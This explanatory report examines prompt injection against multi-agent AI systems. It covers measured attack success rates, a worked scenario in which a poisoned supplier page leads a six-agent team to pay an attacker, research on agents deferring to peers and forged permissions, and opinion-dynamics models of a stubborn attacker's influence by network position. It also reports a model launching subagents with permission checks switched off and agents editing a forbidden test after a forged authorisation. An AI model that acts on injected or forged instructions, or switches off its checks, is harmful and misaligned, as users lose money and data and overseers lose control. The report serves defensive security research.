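# Highly trusted agents as targets of prompt injection in multi-agent AI systems

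## How AI agents work together and how prompt injection reaches them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves and act on one another's messages. Some agents usually have more influence than others. One may assign the work and another may approve it, and the rest often act on what those two write with little checking. This is called deference. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If an agent that the others defer to follows the hidden instructions, the attacker may also influence agents that never read them.

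### The parts of an agent

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a large language model that takes in information, keeps some state from turn to turn, plans a series of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. The language model reads and writes text. Its information about the current task comes from its context window, which is the text it can read at one time. The window starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request, and it fills up as the work proceeds.

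An agent reads from and acts on the outside world through tools. When it needs a web page, it writes a short structured request. Ordinary software around the model fetches the page and places its text in the context window, and the model continues from there. The agent sends emails, runs programs and makes payments the same way.

A context window lasts only as long as the session, so many agents also keep memory files, which are notes they write during one task and read at the start of another. An attacker's text that an agent reads today can end up in these notes and affect an unrelated task weeks later. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which used only ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory, with a 98.2% success rate. That rate doesn't measure any harm the entries do afterwards.

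### Four ways to connect agents

In a star, one agent is the hub and the others, the leaves, talk only to it. The hub is usually an orchestrator, which splits up the task, assigns the parts and acts on the reports that come back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a current use. The company had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, check a near-final draft of the company's report on the new model's alignment against internal discussions. Claude Mythos 5 had access to many internal discussion channels and could direct subagents.

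In a fully connected group, every agent can write to every other. Anthropic set five equal agents to rebuild software from a compiled program and its documentation, and they reached a middling score in half the time that a single agent needed. An orchestrator with as many subagents as it cared to start was slower than the five peers at first but finished with the highest score. Both arrangements used more computing than one agent working alone. (The subagents in that test could also message each other, so the network was a star in how it assigned work and something looser in how it talked.)

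In a chain, each agent's output is the next agent's input. Software teams use chains in which one agent turns a feature request into a specification, the next writes the code and another tests it. With shared memory, agents leave text in a common store instead of addressing each other. Anthropic's five peer agents combined shared memory with direct messages. Each worked in its own copy of the project and shared code through Git, a version-control system. Such mixtures are probably more common than any single arrangement.

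The way agents are connected determines which agents' messages can reach which others. Six agents in a star, with one hub linked to five leaves, have five links, while six fully connected agents have fifteen. The star limits the spread of bad text from a leaf, because the text can reach the other leaves only if the hub passes it on. But text from the hub reaches every other agent in one step. In a chain, bad text affects only the agents further down the line. In a shared store, it can affect any agent that opens the file, including agents started later.

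Agents also differ in how much information they see. In Anthropic's test, each of the five peers saw the full task description, but a subagent saw only the instructions that the orchestrator wrote for it, so only a peer could compare an odd request with what the user had asked for. The orchestrator may also set the conditions its subagents work under. Anthropic's internal monitoring found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with their permission checks switched off, apparently to get the user's task done.

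### Why hidden instructions work

Most software keeps commands and data apart. A spreadsheet, for example, does not carry out a sentence typed into a cell. A language model has no comparable barrier, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins and ends and train models to give the parts different authority, but following those marks is a learned tendency and can fail. The programmer Simon Willison named this problem "prompt injection" in 2022.

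In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox. The agent calls its mail tool, and the surrounding software copies the messages into the context window. One message contains a hidden request from an attacker to send the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The model has only its training to distinguish this request from the user's. If it acts on the attacker's request, it writes a call to the mail tool, which sends the messages because the call is in the correct form and the agent has permission to send mail. The attacker does not need to know who the user is, because the same email works on every inbox whose agent follows the hidden request.

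A successful injection can also have a less dramatic result. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an apartment listing whose hidden text leads an agent to recommend that apartment regardless of the user's criteria. The only result is a bad recommendation, which looks like any other. In a team of agents, this may be harder to deal with than a dramatic action, because the agents routinely pass recommendations to each other.

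Chu attributes the weakness, and every attack on agents' tools in the survey, to an inverted order of authority. Agents should give the most authority to instructions from the developer, followed by the operator (the business that deploys the agent), the user and finally the environment, which includes anything a tool returns. Yet tool results usually enter the context window with no label showing how much the agent should trust them, and most agents treat them as reliable.

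OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's rules. In indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the agent will fetch, and the user is the victim. Indirect injection matters most for teams of agents because the attacker needs access only to something that one of the agents will read.

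### How often single injections succeed

Prompt injection rarely succeeds on the AI laboratories' standard tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* put the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, as of August 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. Its indirect failure rate of 0.21% is about one eighteenth of Sol's.

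Much of this progress comes from training against an artificial attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that is rewarded for finding successful injections, while a set of defending models is rewarded for resisting them and finishing their tasks. In a test on the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI's internal tests use attacks from the same program that supplies the training, so a high score on them is weaker evidence that a model can resist an attacker who works differently.

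The security firm Gray Swan runs a test using 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions, chosen because they worked across many models. Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases, and that an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded in 1.0%. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded against the strongest model from another developer in 9.2% of cases, and against most other developers' models in between 24% and 53%.

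The number of attempts matters because an attacker can always send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, so p is about 0.0007, and the formula gives 1.0% for fifteen attempts, matching the measured figure. Attempts are not always independent, though. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts when it was operating a computer screen without safeguards. At that rate the formula predicts a 98% chance of success by the twentieth attempt, but the measured figure was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, evidently because repeated attempts never succeeded in some scenarios.

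Tests that use a fixed set of attacks overstate how well a model resists prompt injection, because a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic therefore also reports results for Fable 5.1 against attackers who prepared for the specific test. The filters in the last column check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second filter also blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting | Attacker | Successful attempts without filters | Successful attempts with filters |
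|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Adaptive program, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | Stronger version of the same program | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer screen | Adaptive program, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browser | Attacks by professional testers, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% | 0% |

The 56.87% figure should be read with caution because the stronger program trained on the same scenarios it then attacked, which few real attackers can do. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request as possibly related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in that test, and every successful attack went through the older model. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A system can thus be much weaker than its best model, and a team of agents that deliberately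 runs cheap models in minor roles is exposed in the same way.

A good 2026 model will resist nearly all injections copied from a public collection, but a patient attacker who knows the target can still expect to succeed sometimes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### A message from a fellow agent

All these figures are for an agent that reads outside material itself. A message from another agent enters the context window in much the same way. In Anthropic's five-agent team, the software inserts a teammate's message directly after the recipient's next tool result. If the teammate has read a page containing a prompt injection, its message may include some of the attacker's words, either copied or worked into a summary. Those words may include an instruction for each agent that reads them to repeat them to other agents.

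A message from another agent carries more authority than a web page. Chu notes that agents trust messages from peers according to the sender's role or rank. An agent loses very little by ignoring all instructions on web pages, but it can't do its job if it ignores all instructions from its orchestrator. Nor can it easily check a message claiming that the user has approved something. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

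Laboratories have tested prompt injection through messages between agents much less than through other channels. Anthropic tests for injection in four settings (coding, tool use, computer screens and web browsers) but has no separate test for messages between agents, and it says its automated audit of the model's behaviour has thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios. Outside researchers have begun to study the problem. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes a safeguard by James Peters-Gill and colleagues for the risk that arises when one agent hands work to another. The safeguard stopped every attack in a test built for agent teams. On a separate benchmark, agents using it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with safeguards on each agent individually.

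### A team of six

Suppose a small firm runs six agents in a star, with an orchestrator at the hub. The other five communicate only through the orchestrator, except for a file of notes that all six can read. The firm asks the agents to choose a supplier of exchange-rate data, connect the data to its website and pay the first invoice.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request and the other agents' reports | Assign work and act on reports |
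| Web reader | Web pages | Report what it finds |
| Coder | The firm's code and its assignments | Change the code |
| Reviewer | The coder's changes | Approve or reject them |
| Finance agent | The firm's accounts and its payment instructions | Pay invoices |
| Memory keeper | Results that the orchestrator wants to keep | Write the shared notes |

Only the web reader sees text from outside the firm, which seems prudent because it cannot spend money or change code. Suppose it is as robust as Fable 5.1 was in Gray Swan's test, where 0.07% of attack attempts succeeded. Most pages contain no attack, but if over months of work the web reader reads a thousand that do, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one half.

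Suppose the web reader follows hidden instructions on a page that appears to belong to a real supplier. It recommends the supplier and gives the attacker's bank account for payment. The orchestrator receives this report from its own web reader, in the usual form and on the subject it asked about, and instructs the finance agent to pay. The finance agent may be excellent at resisting hidden text on web pages, but it has only the orchestrator's instruction, with an amount and an account number, so it pays. The memory keeper then files the account number in the shared notes, and when the next invoice falls due, the team can pay the attacker again without any agent revisiting the page.

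## What it means for one agent to defer to another

One agent defers to another when it acts on the other's word with less checking than it would give the same words from a stranger. The finance agent in the team of six paid the attacker because the instruction came from the orchestrator. It would probably have checked the amount and account number first if they had arrived in an email from an unknown sender.

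To measure deference, keep a message fixed, change only its sender, and count how often the recipient acts without checking:

D(s) = P(acts unchecked | message from s) − P(acts unchecked | same message from a stranger)

If the finance agent pays 90% of invoices unchecked when the orchestrator sends them and 20% when a stranger does, D is 70 percentage points. That value holds only for invoices, and the same agent may give no weight to the orchestrator's opinion on tax law.

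### Belief, obedience and permission

An agent can defer by believing a claim, as the orchestrator did when it accepted the web reader's report about the supplier. It can also obey an instruction, as the finance agent did when it paid. Or it can accept permission, treating a rule as lifted because another agent says so. Suppose the coder may not touch the payment code without the user's approval, and the orchestrator writes that the user has approved. The coder doesn't have to act on this permission, but it may now make changes that nobody requested, perhaps long after the message.

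Small samples in *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) suggest that a model can ignore a peer's bad example and still accept a forged permission. Zhang gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven software repairs that no correct change to the code could complete, because a test they were forbidden to edit required the wrong result. In some runs, the agent read that a peer had edited the test without penalty. No agent copied the peer, even under instructions that did not mention peers. In other runs, a forged message said that a human in charge had authorised the edit. Fable never edited the test in these runs, but Sol did in two of seven when it had a full set of editing tools, and Gemini did in one of five under different instructions, then undid the edit on its next turn.

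Going along with a claim also differs from believing it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) measured the internal activity of agents that had given in to a majority of their peers. On average, these agents still represented the premise behind their original answer, as well as a premise that fitted the peers' answer. The definition of deference refers to acting because, for security, what an agent does with a claim matters more than whether it believes the claim.

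### Trustworthiness, ability and network position

Trustworthiness is how reliable an agent is, while deference depends on how other agents treat it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) shows how far the two can differ. The researchers asked 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) questions with one right answer, after showing each model the same wrong answer from seven peers. When the peers had no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.4% when the researchers assigned a model and its peers to the same colour group, and fell to 4.2% when the peers had the other colour, although the colours carried no information about who was likely to be right. Reasoning before answering cut the unlabelled rate to 6.7% and removed most of the group effect.

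An agent's ability also does not determine whether other agents defer to it. The coder may write better code than anyone at the firm, but it still sends every change to the reviewer. The coder would also follow the orchestrator's instructions even if the orchestrator ran on a weaker model.

An agent can have a central, influential position in a network and still receive little deference. A hub that only forwards mail handles every message, but each message arrives under its author's name, and recipients check it according to how much they trust that author. They defer to the hub only on whether the text is what the author wrote. An attacker who controls the hub can still drop, delay or alter messages. If authors signed their messages cryptographically, recipients could detect alterations and would not have to trust the hub even on that point.

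By contrast, a reviewer at the edge of the network can have few links and still receive a lot of deference. The reviewer in the team of six is linked only to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator installs whatever the reviewer approves, the reviewer receives more deference on code than any other agent, even though it has no more links than the web reader. The orchestrator defers to the reviewer in two ways, by believing that the code is safe and by treating the approval as permission to install it.

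A shared memory file is harder to classify. All six agents may follow the notes in it, but a file isn't an agent and has no judgement that an attacker could mislead. The agents are best described as deferring to whoever wrote the notes, usually without knowing who that was. An attacker who can write to the file can therefore gain their deference without capturing any agent.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) measured how readily models act on such notes. One model condensed an organisation's history into memory, and a second model acted on the memory without seeing the history. In one case, an approver let a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee, then later narrowed this to lunches. An accounting record with no authority over permissions then listed the vendor under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first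 model copied this category into memory, and the second placed a $6,000 order for refreshments. Across the tests, the memory wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Where it did, the second model acted on the false permission in 99.0% of trials. The tests involved no attacker, and each memory belonged to one agent rather than a team. However, agents that share a file rely on whoever writes to it in the same way.

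### Evidence that models defer to peers

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on requests from peers. The researchers tried to get agents to install malware that would give an attacker remote control of a test computer, and they delivered the command in three ways. In the first, a user typed it. In the second, it was hidden in white text in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. In the third, an agent that answered questions from documents read the hidden text. It could not run programs, so it passed the command to a second agent, which could run programs but never saw the document.

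Two sets of figures circulate because the paper has been revised. An early version covered 17 models. The latest covers 18, using six prompts with up to three runs each, and counts a model as vulnerable if any run succeeds. Because that rule produces high percentages, the last column below instead counts every combination of model and prompt in the latest version's detailed results.

| Route of the command | Vulnerable models, early version | Vulnerable models, latest version | Successful model and prompt combinations, latest version |
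|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by a user | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Hidden in a document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Sent by a peer agent | 82.4% | 100% | about 81% |

On this stricter count, requests from a peer succeeded only modestly more often than requests from a user. The difference is much larger for the most cautious models. Llama 4 refused all six prompts when they came from a user or a document, but ran the malware for four of the six when they came from a peer. Claude Opus 4 ran it for two prompts from a user, one from a document, and five from a peer.

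Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this to trust between agents, but more than the sender changed. The user's prompts and the hidden text surrounded the command with manipulative demands for immediate action, while the second agent received the command alone, which may have looked less suspicious. Its standing instructions also told it that other agents would ask it to complete operations. A cleaner test would have had a user send the same command, without the demands, to an agent with the same instructions. The models date from November 2024 to July 2025, and the leading models of 2026 resist direct injection far better, so the percentages probably do not describe current systems.

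The outcome also depended on the second agent's tools. The researchers repeated the test on three models with a tool that could only check a network connection. Attacks through the user's prompt and the document still succeeded, because the models passed the attacker's extra command to the tool along with the network address. The peer's request failed on all three models, because the second agent extracted only the address. With a file-search tool that had an option for running other programs, the peer's request again succeeded on all three.

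Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, came closer to changing only the relationship. They paired two copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 and built trust between them through three rounds of friendly conversation, through a scripted friendly conversation, or through instructions describing a long collaboration. One copy then tried to change the other's answer to a contentious question, using the same argument whether or not trust had been built. Every method of building trust made the argument significantly more persuasive. Telling a model only that its partner was another AI had much less effect.

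The same researchers also used a psychology questionnaire to ask the models how much they trusted their partners, and had them play investment games with budgets of up to $100,000. Methods that raised trust on one kind of measure often had little effect on the others, and some lowered trust on them. A developer who asks an agent how much it trusts a partner may therefore learn little about how easily that partner could mislead it.

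In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran a third experiment, in which they set how much one agent trusted another. In each of 1,488 exchanges, the first agent held sensitive information and the second needed some of it for a task. For instance, a project manager might need a team's total payroll but not each person's salary. As the researchers raised the trust level from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of exchanges in which the first agent revealed too much rose from 5% to 41% for a GPT model and from 5% to 71% for Llama-3-8B.

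The effect is partly built into the experiment, because the trust setting also loosened the rules for refusing a request. Xu and colleagues report that higher trust also made the agents more successful at their tasks, which is the "paradox" of the title. But the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B are identical to the rates at which it revealed too much, so the evidence for this benefit is doubtful.

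### The case for attacking a trusted agent

The idea that attackers should aim at highly trusted agents rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Agents in a team act on the word of some members more than others.
2. The output of those members gets less checking.
3. Injected text can reach those members.
4. Therefore, an attacker who captures one of them gains more per success than by capturing an ordinary agent.

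**Unequal deference.** The first premise is less obvious for equal agents than for ranked ones. In Zhang's experiments with teams of three equal agents, when one posted a diagnosis of a bug, the others usually inspected the code themselves before agreeing or changing course. But those agents could all read the same files, whereas in a star topology the developer deliberately makes the agents unequal.

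Training models to resist their peers also has a drawback. The title of *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) indicates that making a model better at resisting wrong peers also makes it less receptive to right ones. The first premise is therefore safe to assume for most teams with an orchestrator, though how much agents defer will vary by model.

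Given the definition of deference, the second premise, less checking, seems to add to the first only if it covers checking by anyone, including human reviewers and automatic tests. But a firm may well check its orchestrator's payments more carefully than its web reader's notes, because more is at stake.

Models can also check too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) evaluated seven models on 324 scenarios in which a model could rely on a partner, help it or pay to test its work. Six of the seven kept buying tests that cost more than they could save. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios where no test was worthwhile. In one scenario, all six of these models bought a test that cost 0.30 units but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. The seventh model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not buy it, and made the best choice at every stage in 96.9% of all scenarios.

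Good judgement about ordinary errors can make an agent vulnerable to attack, though. Suppose that a check costs c and catches every error, that a message is wrong with probability q, and that acting on a wrong message loses L. The check is worthwhile only if qL is greater than c. For a $5,000 payment and a $10 check, q must exceed 0.2%. If the orchestrator is wrong once in a thousand payments, a sensible finance agent will skip the check. But that error rate comes from honest mistakes, and an attacker can choose when the orchestrator is wrong and how much money is lost. Because it is well calibrated, an agent like Sol might skip a check that would have caught the attack. This remains a conjecture, because Chu and Huang's scenarios specified how partners behave and what every action costs, which real teams rarely know.

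**Reach.** The third premise faces the most serious objection, that a sensible developer will keep trusted agents away from outside text or guard them better. The orchestrator in the team of six, for example, never opens a web page. The closest evidence on whether such isolation is enough comes from Lupinacci and colleagues, whose second agent installed the malware without ever reading the poisoned document. However, that agent was deferring to another agent that had read it. An orchestrator that reads only its subagents' reports is in a similar position, but the experiment did not test one.

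Developers can narrow the channel further by letting subagents report only in fixed fields, such as a name, an amount and an account number. The failed attack through the network tool suggests that narrow channels help. They will not stop every attack, because a field that accepts a real supplier's account number also accepts an attacker's.

Better guarding makes an agent a less attractive target, but an attacker may still prefer it if capturing it is worth enough. If an attack on an agent succeeds with probability p and is then worth g to the attacker, its expected value is pg. Suppose that a firm runs its orchestrator on Claude Fable 5.1 and its web reader on a weaker model, and that an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeds 1.0% of the time against the orchestrator and 24% against the web reader, as in Gray Swan's test. The orchestrator would then be the better direct target only if capturing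 it were worth more than 24 times as much as capturing the web reader.

The attacker may not have to choose between the web reader and the orchestrator, though. Chu's survey describes how one compromised subagent can spread an attack to a whole team through the trust between its members. If the orchestrator in this example passes on the attacker's request in one of every ten cases where the web reader is compromised, the request reaches the other agents with the orchestrator's authority 2.4% of the time. That is more than twice the 1.0% for attacking the orchestrator directly.

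Even if all three premises hold, the value of capturing a trusted agent depends on what the agents that defer to it can do. If an orchestrator's subagents only write summaries, an attacker who captures it can do little more than corrupt those summaries. An attacker who wants money could also try to capture the finance agent directly, since it can make payments whether or not any other agent defers to it. A trusted agent is the better target when the agents that can do serious damage are hard to reach directly and act on what it tells them with little checking.

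## How far one agent can sway the beliefs of a group

The value of capturing a trusted agent depends partly on how far that agent can move the others' beliefs. Statisticians and sociologists have studied this in human groups for decades, using models that treat an opinion as a number and give exact formulas for each member's influence. In 2026 several research teams tested these models on groups of AI agents. The models predict fairly reliably which position in a network is most dangerous, but they are much less reliable at predicting what a group will end up believing.

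### Repeated averaging

The simplest model comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In each round, every member replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, usually including its own. If x_j(t) is agent j's opinion after t rounds, such as the probability it gives to a supplier being genuine, and w_ij is the trust weight that agent i gives to agent j, then

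x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Each agent's trust weights add up to 1 and never change. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, give the standard result. If every agent can reach every other through some chain of links, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion, the group converges on a single opinion:

final opinion = Σ_j π_j x_j(0)

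Agent j's share of the outcome, π_j, depends on which agents listen to it, how much weight each one gives it (w_ij), and how large their own shares are (π_j = Σ_i π_i w_ij).

Consider a star network in which one hub is connected to five leaves. Each agent gives half its trust to itself and half to its neighbours, and the hub divides its half equally among the leaves. The hub's initial opinion then contributes 50% of the group's final opinion and each leaf's contributes 10%, so the hub has five times the influence of a leaf even when every agent behaves honestly. An attacker that states a false opinion once and then averages like everyone else gets no more than the share of the agent it controls, but it has far more influence if it refuses to average.

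### An agent that never changes its mind

Suppose the hub of this star is an attacker that keeps repeating the opinion 1, while the leaves start at 0. Every round, each leaf moves halfway to the attacker's opinion, first to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. After ten rounds, each leaf is within 0.001 of the attacker's opinion.

In any connected group of averaging agents, if one member never changes its opinion, all the others eventually adopt it. Once opinions have settled, each honest agent's opinion must equal the weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. The honest agent whose opinion is furthest from the attacker's can meet this condition only if its neighbours' opinions are all equally far away, and the same is then true of their neighbours. Following the links eventually leads to the attacker, whose distance from its own opinion is zero, so every honest agent's distance must also be zero.

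As long as the attacker's trust weight is above zero, it changes how long capture takes but not this outcome. If the attacker in the six-agent star is a leaf instead of the hub, the honest agents have moved only about 40% of the way after ten rounds, and they need about 86 rounds to get within 1%. If such a team acted after ten rounds, it would be well short of complete capture.

### Adding attachment to a prior belief

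DeGroot's agents have nothing to pull them back towards what they first thought. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added such a pull in 1990. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply the Friedkin–Johnsen model to AI agents in this form:

b_i(t + 1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

- **Prior belief:** s_i is what agent i believed before it heard from anyone, whether because of its training or its instructions. The number γ_i, between 0 and 1, is its stubbornness, or how strongly it returns to that belief every round.
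- **Retention:** b_i(t) is the agent's current belief, and α_i determines how much of it the agent carries into the next round.
- **Peer influence:** the sum is the weighted average of what the agent's peers currently believe, as in DeGroot's model.

With γ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, for example, an agent's next belief is 25% prior belief, 37.5% current belief and 37.5% peer opinion. If its prior is 0 and its only neighbour always says 1, its belief rises to 0.375, then 0.52, then 0.57, and settles at 0.6. That final figure is the agent's peer pull, which Abedini and colleagues write as ψ:

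ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

An agent's settled belief is then ψ times what its peers say plus (1 − ψ) times its prior. Greater stubbornness (γ) always lowers ψ, but greater retention (α) lowers it only if the agent also has some stubbornness. When γ is zero, ψ equals 1 for any α below 1, so an agent that is slow to change its mind but has no attachment to its prior still ends up believing what its peers say, only later. Abedini and colleagues suggest increasing retention by telling agents to examine peers' claims critically. In their model, that advice gives lasting protection only to agents that also keep giving some weight to their prior.

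The attacker can no longer take over completely. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) shows more generally that, in a connected group with some stubbornness, each agent's final opinion is a fixed weighted average of everyone's starting opinions. One can therefore calculate exactly how much of the outcome comes from the attacker.

### The attacker's share in each position

Abedini and colleagues consider a group of N agents in which one attacker never changes its opinion and every honest agent has the same peer pull ψ. The attacker's share, r, is how far the group's average final opinion moves for each one-unit change in the attacker's fixed opinion. The average includes the attacker, so its own opinion always contributes 1/N to r.

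If the attacker is the hub of a star, each leaf hears nobody else, and a fraction ψ of its final belief comes from the attacker:

r = [1 + (N − 1)ψ] / N

In a fully connected group, let w be the trust weight that each honest agent gives the attacker, and x the fraction of each honest agent's final belief that comes from the attacker. An honest agent takes in the attacker's opinion directly with weight w, and indirectly through its honest peers with weight 1 − w. So x = ψ[w + (1 − w)x], which gives

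x = ψw / [1 − ψ(1 − w)] and r = [1 + (N − 1)x] / N

If the attacker is a leaf, its opinion must pass through an honest hub before it reaches anyone else. Let h be the fraction of the hub's belief that comes from the attacker. The other leaves then take in ψh, and

h = ψw / [1 − ψ²(1 − w)] and r = [1 + h + (N − 2)ψh] / N

For six agents with a peer pull of 0.6, where each agent trusts its peers equally so that w is 0.2, the results are:

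| Attacker's position | Part of each honest agent's belief that comes from the attacker | Attacker's share of the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Fully connected | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Leaf | 0.17 for the hub, 0.10 for each other leaf | 0.26 |

The last column understates the differences between the positions because the attacker's own opinion makes up one sixth of the group average. Among the five honest agents, the average influence is 0.60, 0.23 and 0.11.

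The formulas also show when an attacker's share exceeds one half. With six agents, an attacker at the hub needs only a peer pull above 0.4. If the peer pull is 0.6, an attacker in a fully connected group needs 44% of every honest agent's trust, and an attacker at a leaf needs 97% of the hub's trust.

These results assume that all the agents judge the same question and that each has a prior belief about it. In a team of specialists, the hub may have no prior and only one source. In the team of six, for example, the orchestrator had no prior belief about the supplier's account number until the web reader reported one. In the model, such a hub has a peer pull of 1 and places all its trust in the web reader, so it fully adopts the belief of an attacker who controls the web reader. If the other leaves still have a peer pull of 0.6, that attacker's share is 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an attacker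 who controls the hub. The ranking of positions therefore applies to groups that debate a shared question, and it can fail when one agent is the only source of a fact.

### Whether adding honest agents helps

In the model, one attacker matters less in a larger group only if its trust weight falls as the group grows. The table compares an attacker that gets the same trust as everyone else with one whose trust weight stays at 0.2 whatever the group size. The peer pull is 0.6 in both cases.

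| Agents | Hub | Fully connected, equal trust | Leaf, equal trust | Fully connected, trust fixed at 0.2 | Leaf, trust fixed at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The hub column barely changes because each new leaf also listens only to the hub. An attacker elsewhere might keep a fixed weight by writing longer or more confident messages than its peers, or by being the one specialist everyone consults. If a firm's agents all rely on one security reviewer, adding twenty more that rely on the same reviewer would barely dilute its influence.

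A large star limits what a leaf can achieve, at least while the agents are working on the same question. With a peer pull of 0.6, a leaf attacker in a very large star can't reach a share of one half, even if the hub listens only to the attacker. Reaching one half would take a peer pull above about 0.71.

### An experiment with six models

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, using 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets. CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and the ToolBench questions asked which software tool suited a user's request. Each question had five options. Each agent first answered alone, then exchanged messages with its neighbours for ten rounds, stating after each round how probable it thought each option was. Five of the six agents were honest, and the sixth had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view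 and never give it up.

The attack success rate is the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one, on questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. It averaged 0.65 for a hub attacker, 0.33 for an attacker in a fully connected group and 0.24 for a leaf attacker. Without an attacker, between 0% and 14% of answers went wrong, depending on the model and dataset. The averages below, calculated from the detailed results, show how much the models differed.

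| Model | Hub | Fully connected | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The attacker was most effective at the hub with every model. The difference was most striking with GPT-5 mini, which the attacker almost never swayed when the model also received messages from honest agents, but swayed about two thirds of the time when it received messages only from the attacker. This suggests that a developer could learn little from a model's behaviour in open discussion about its safety as a leaf, where it receives messages only from the hub.

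The experiment supports the predicted order of the positions but not the exact shares, even though the success rates of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.24 are close to the calculated shares of 0.67, 0.36 and 0.26. The shares measure how far opinions move on average, including the attacker's own, while the success rates measure the proportion of other agents whose final answer is wrong. An agent can move a long way towards the attacker without changing its answer, or change its answer after a small move. The close match also depends on the peer pull of 0.6, which is only illustrative. A value of 0.4 would have given a hub share of 0.50, and 0.8 would have given 0.83.

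In one run, a leaf attacker persuaded a whole group of Gemini 3 Flash agents within two rounds. The question asked for a tool to send a text message, and all five honest agents at first chose the obvious one, "SMS_v2". The attacker argued that this name was a decoy and that the real tool was "petFood". After one round the hub put a probability of 0.8 on petFood, although its four honest neighbours had all given the right answer. All the agents still agreed with the attacker after ten rounds. With equal trust weights, averaging could not have moved the hub nearly that far in one round, so the hub evidently gave the attacker's ingenious argument much more weight than the ordinary arguments of its honest neighbours.

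The experiment covers only a small part of what agent teams do. Its agents answered multiple-choice questions, which have a fixed list of answers and no consequences, whereas an agent that approves a payment can look at an invoice or ask for confirmation. The main tests used six agents. In further tests with four to eight, adding honest agents generally reduced the attacker's success but did not overcome the advantage of the hub.

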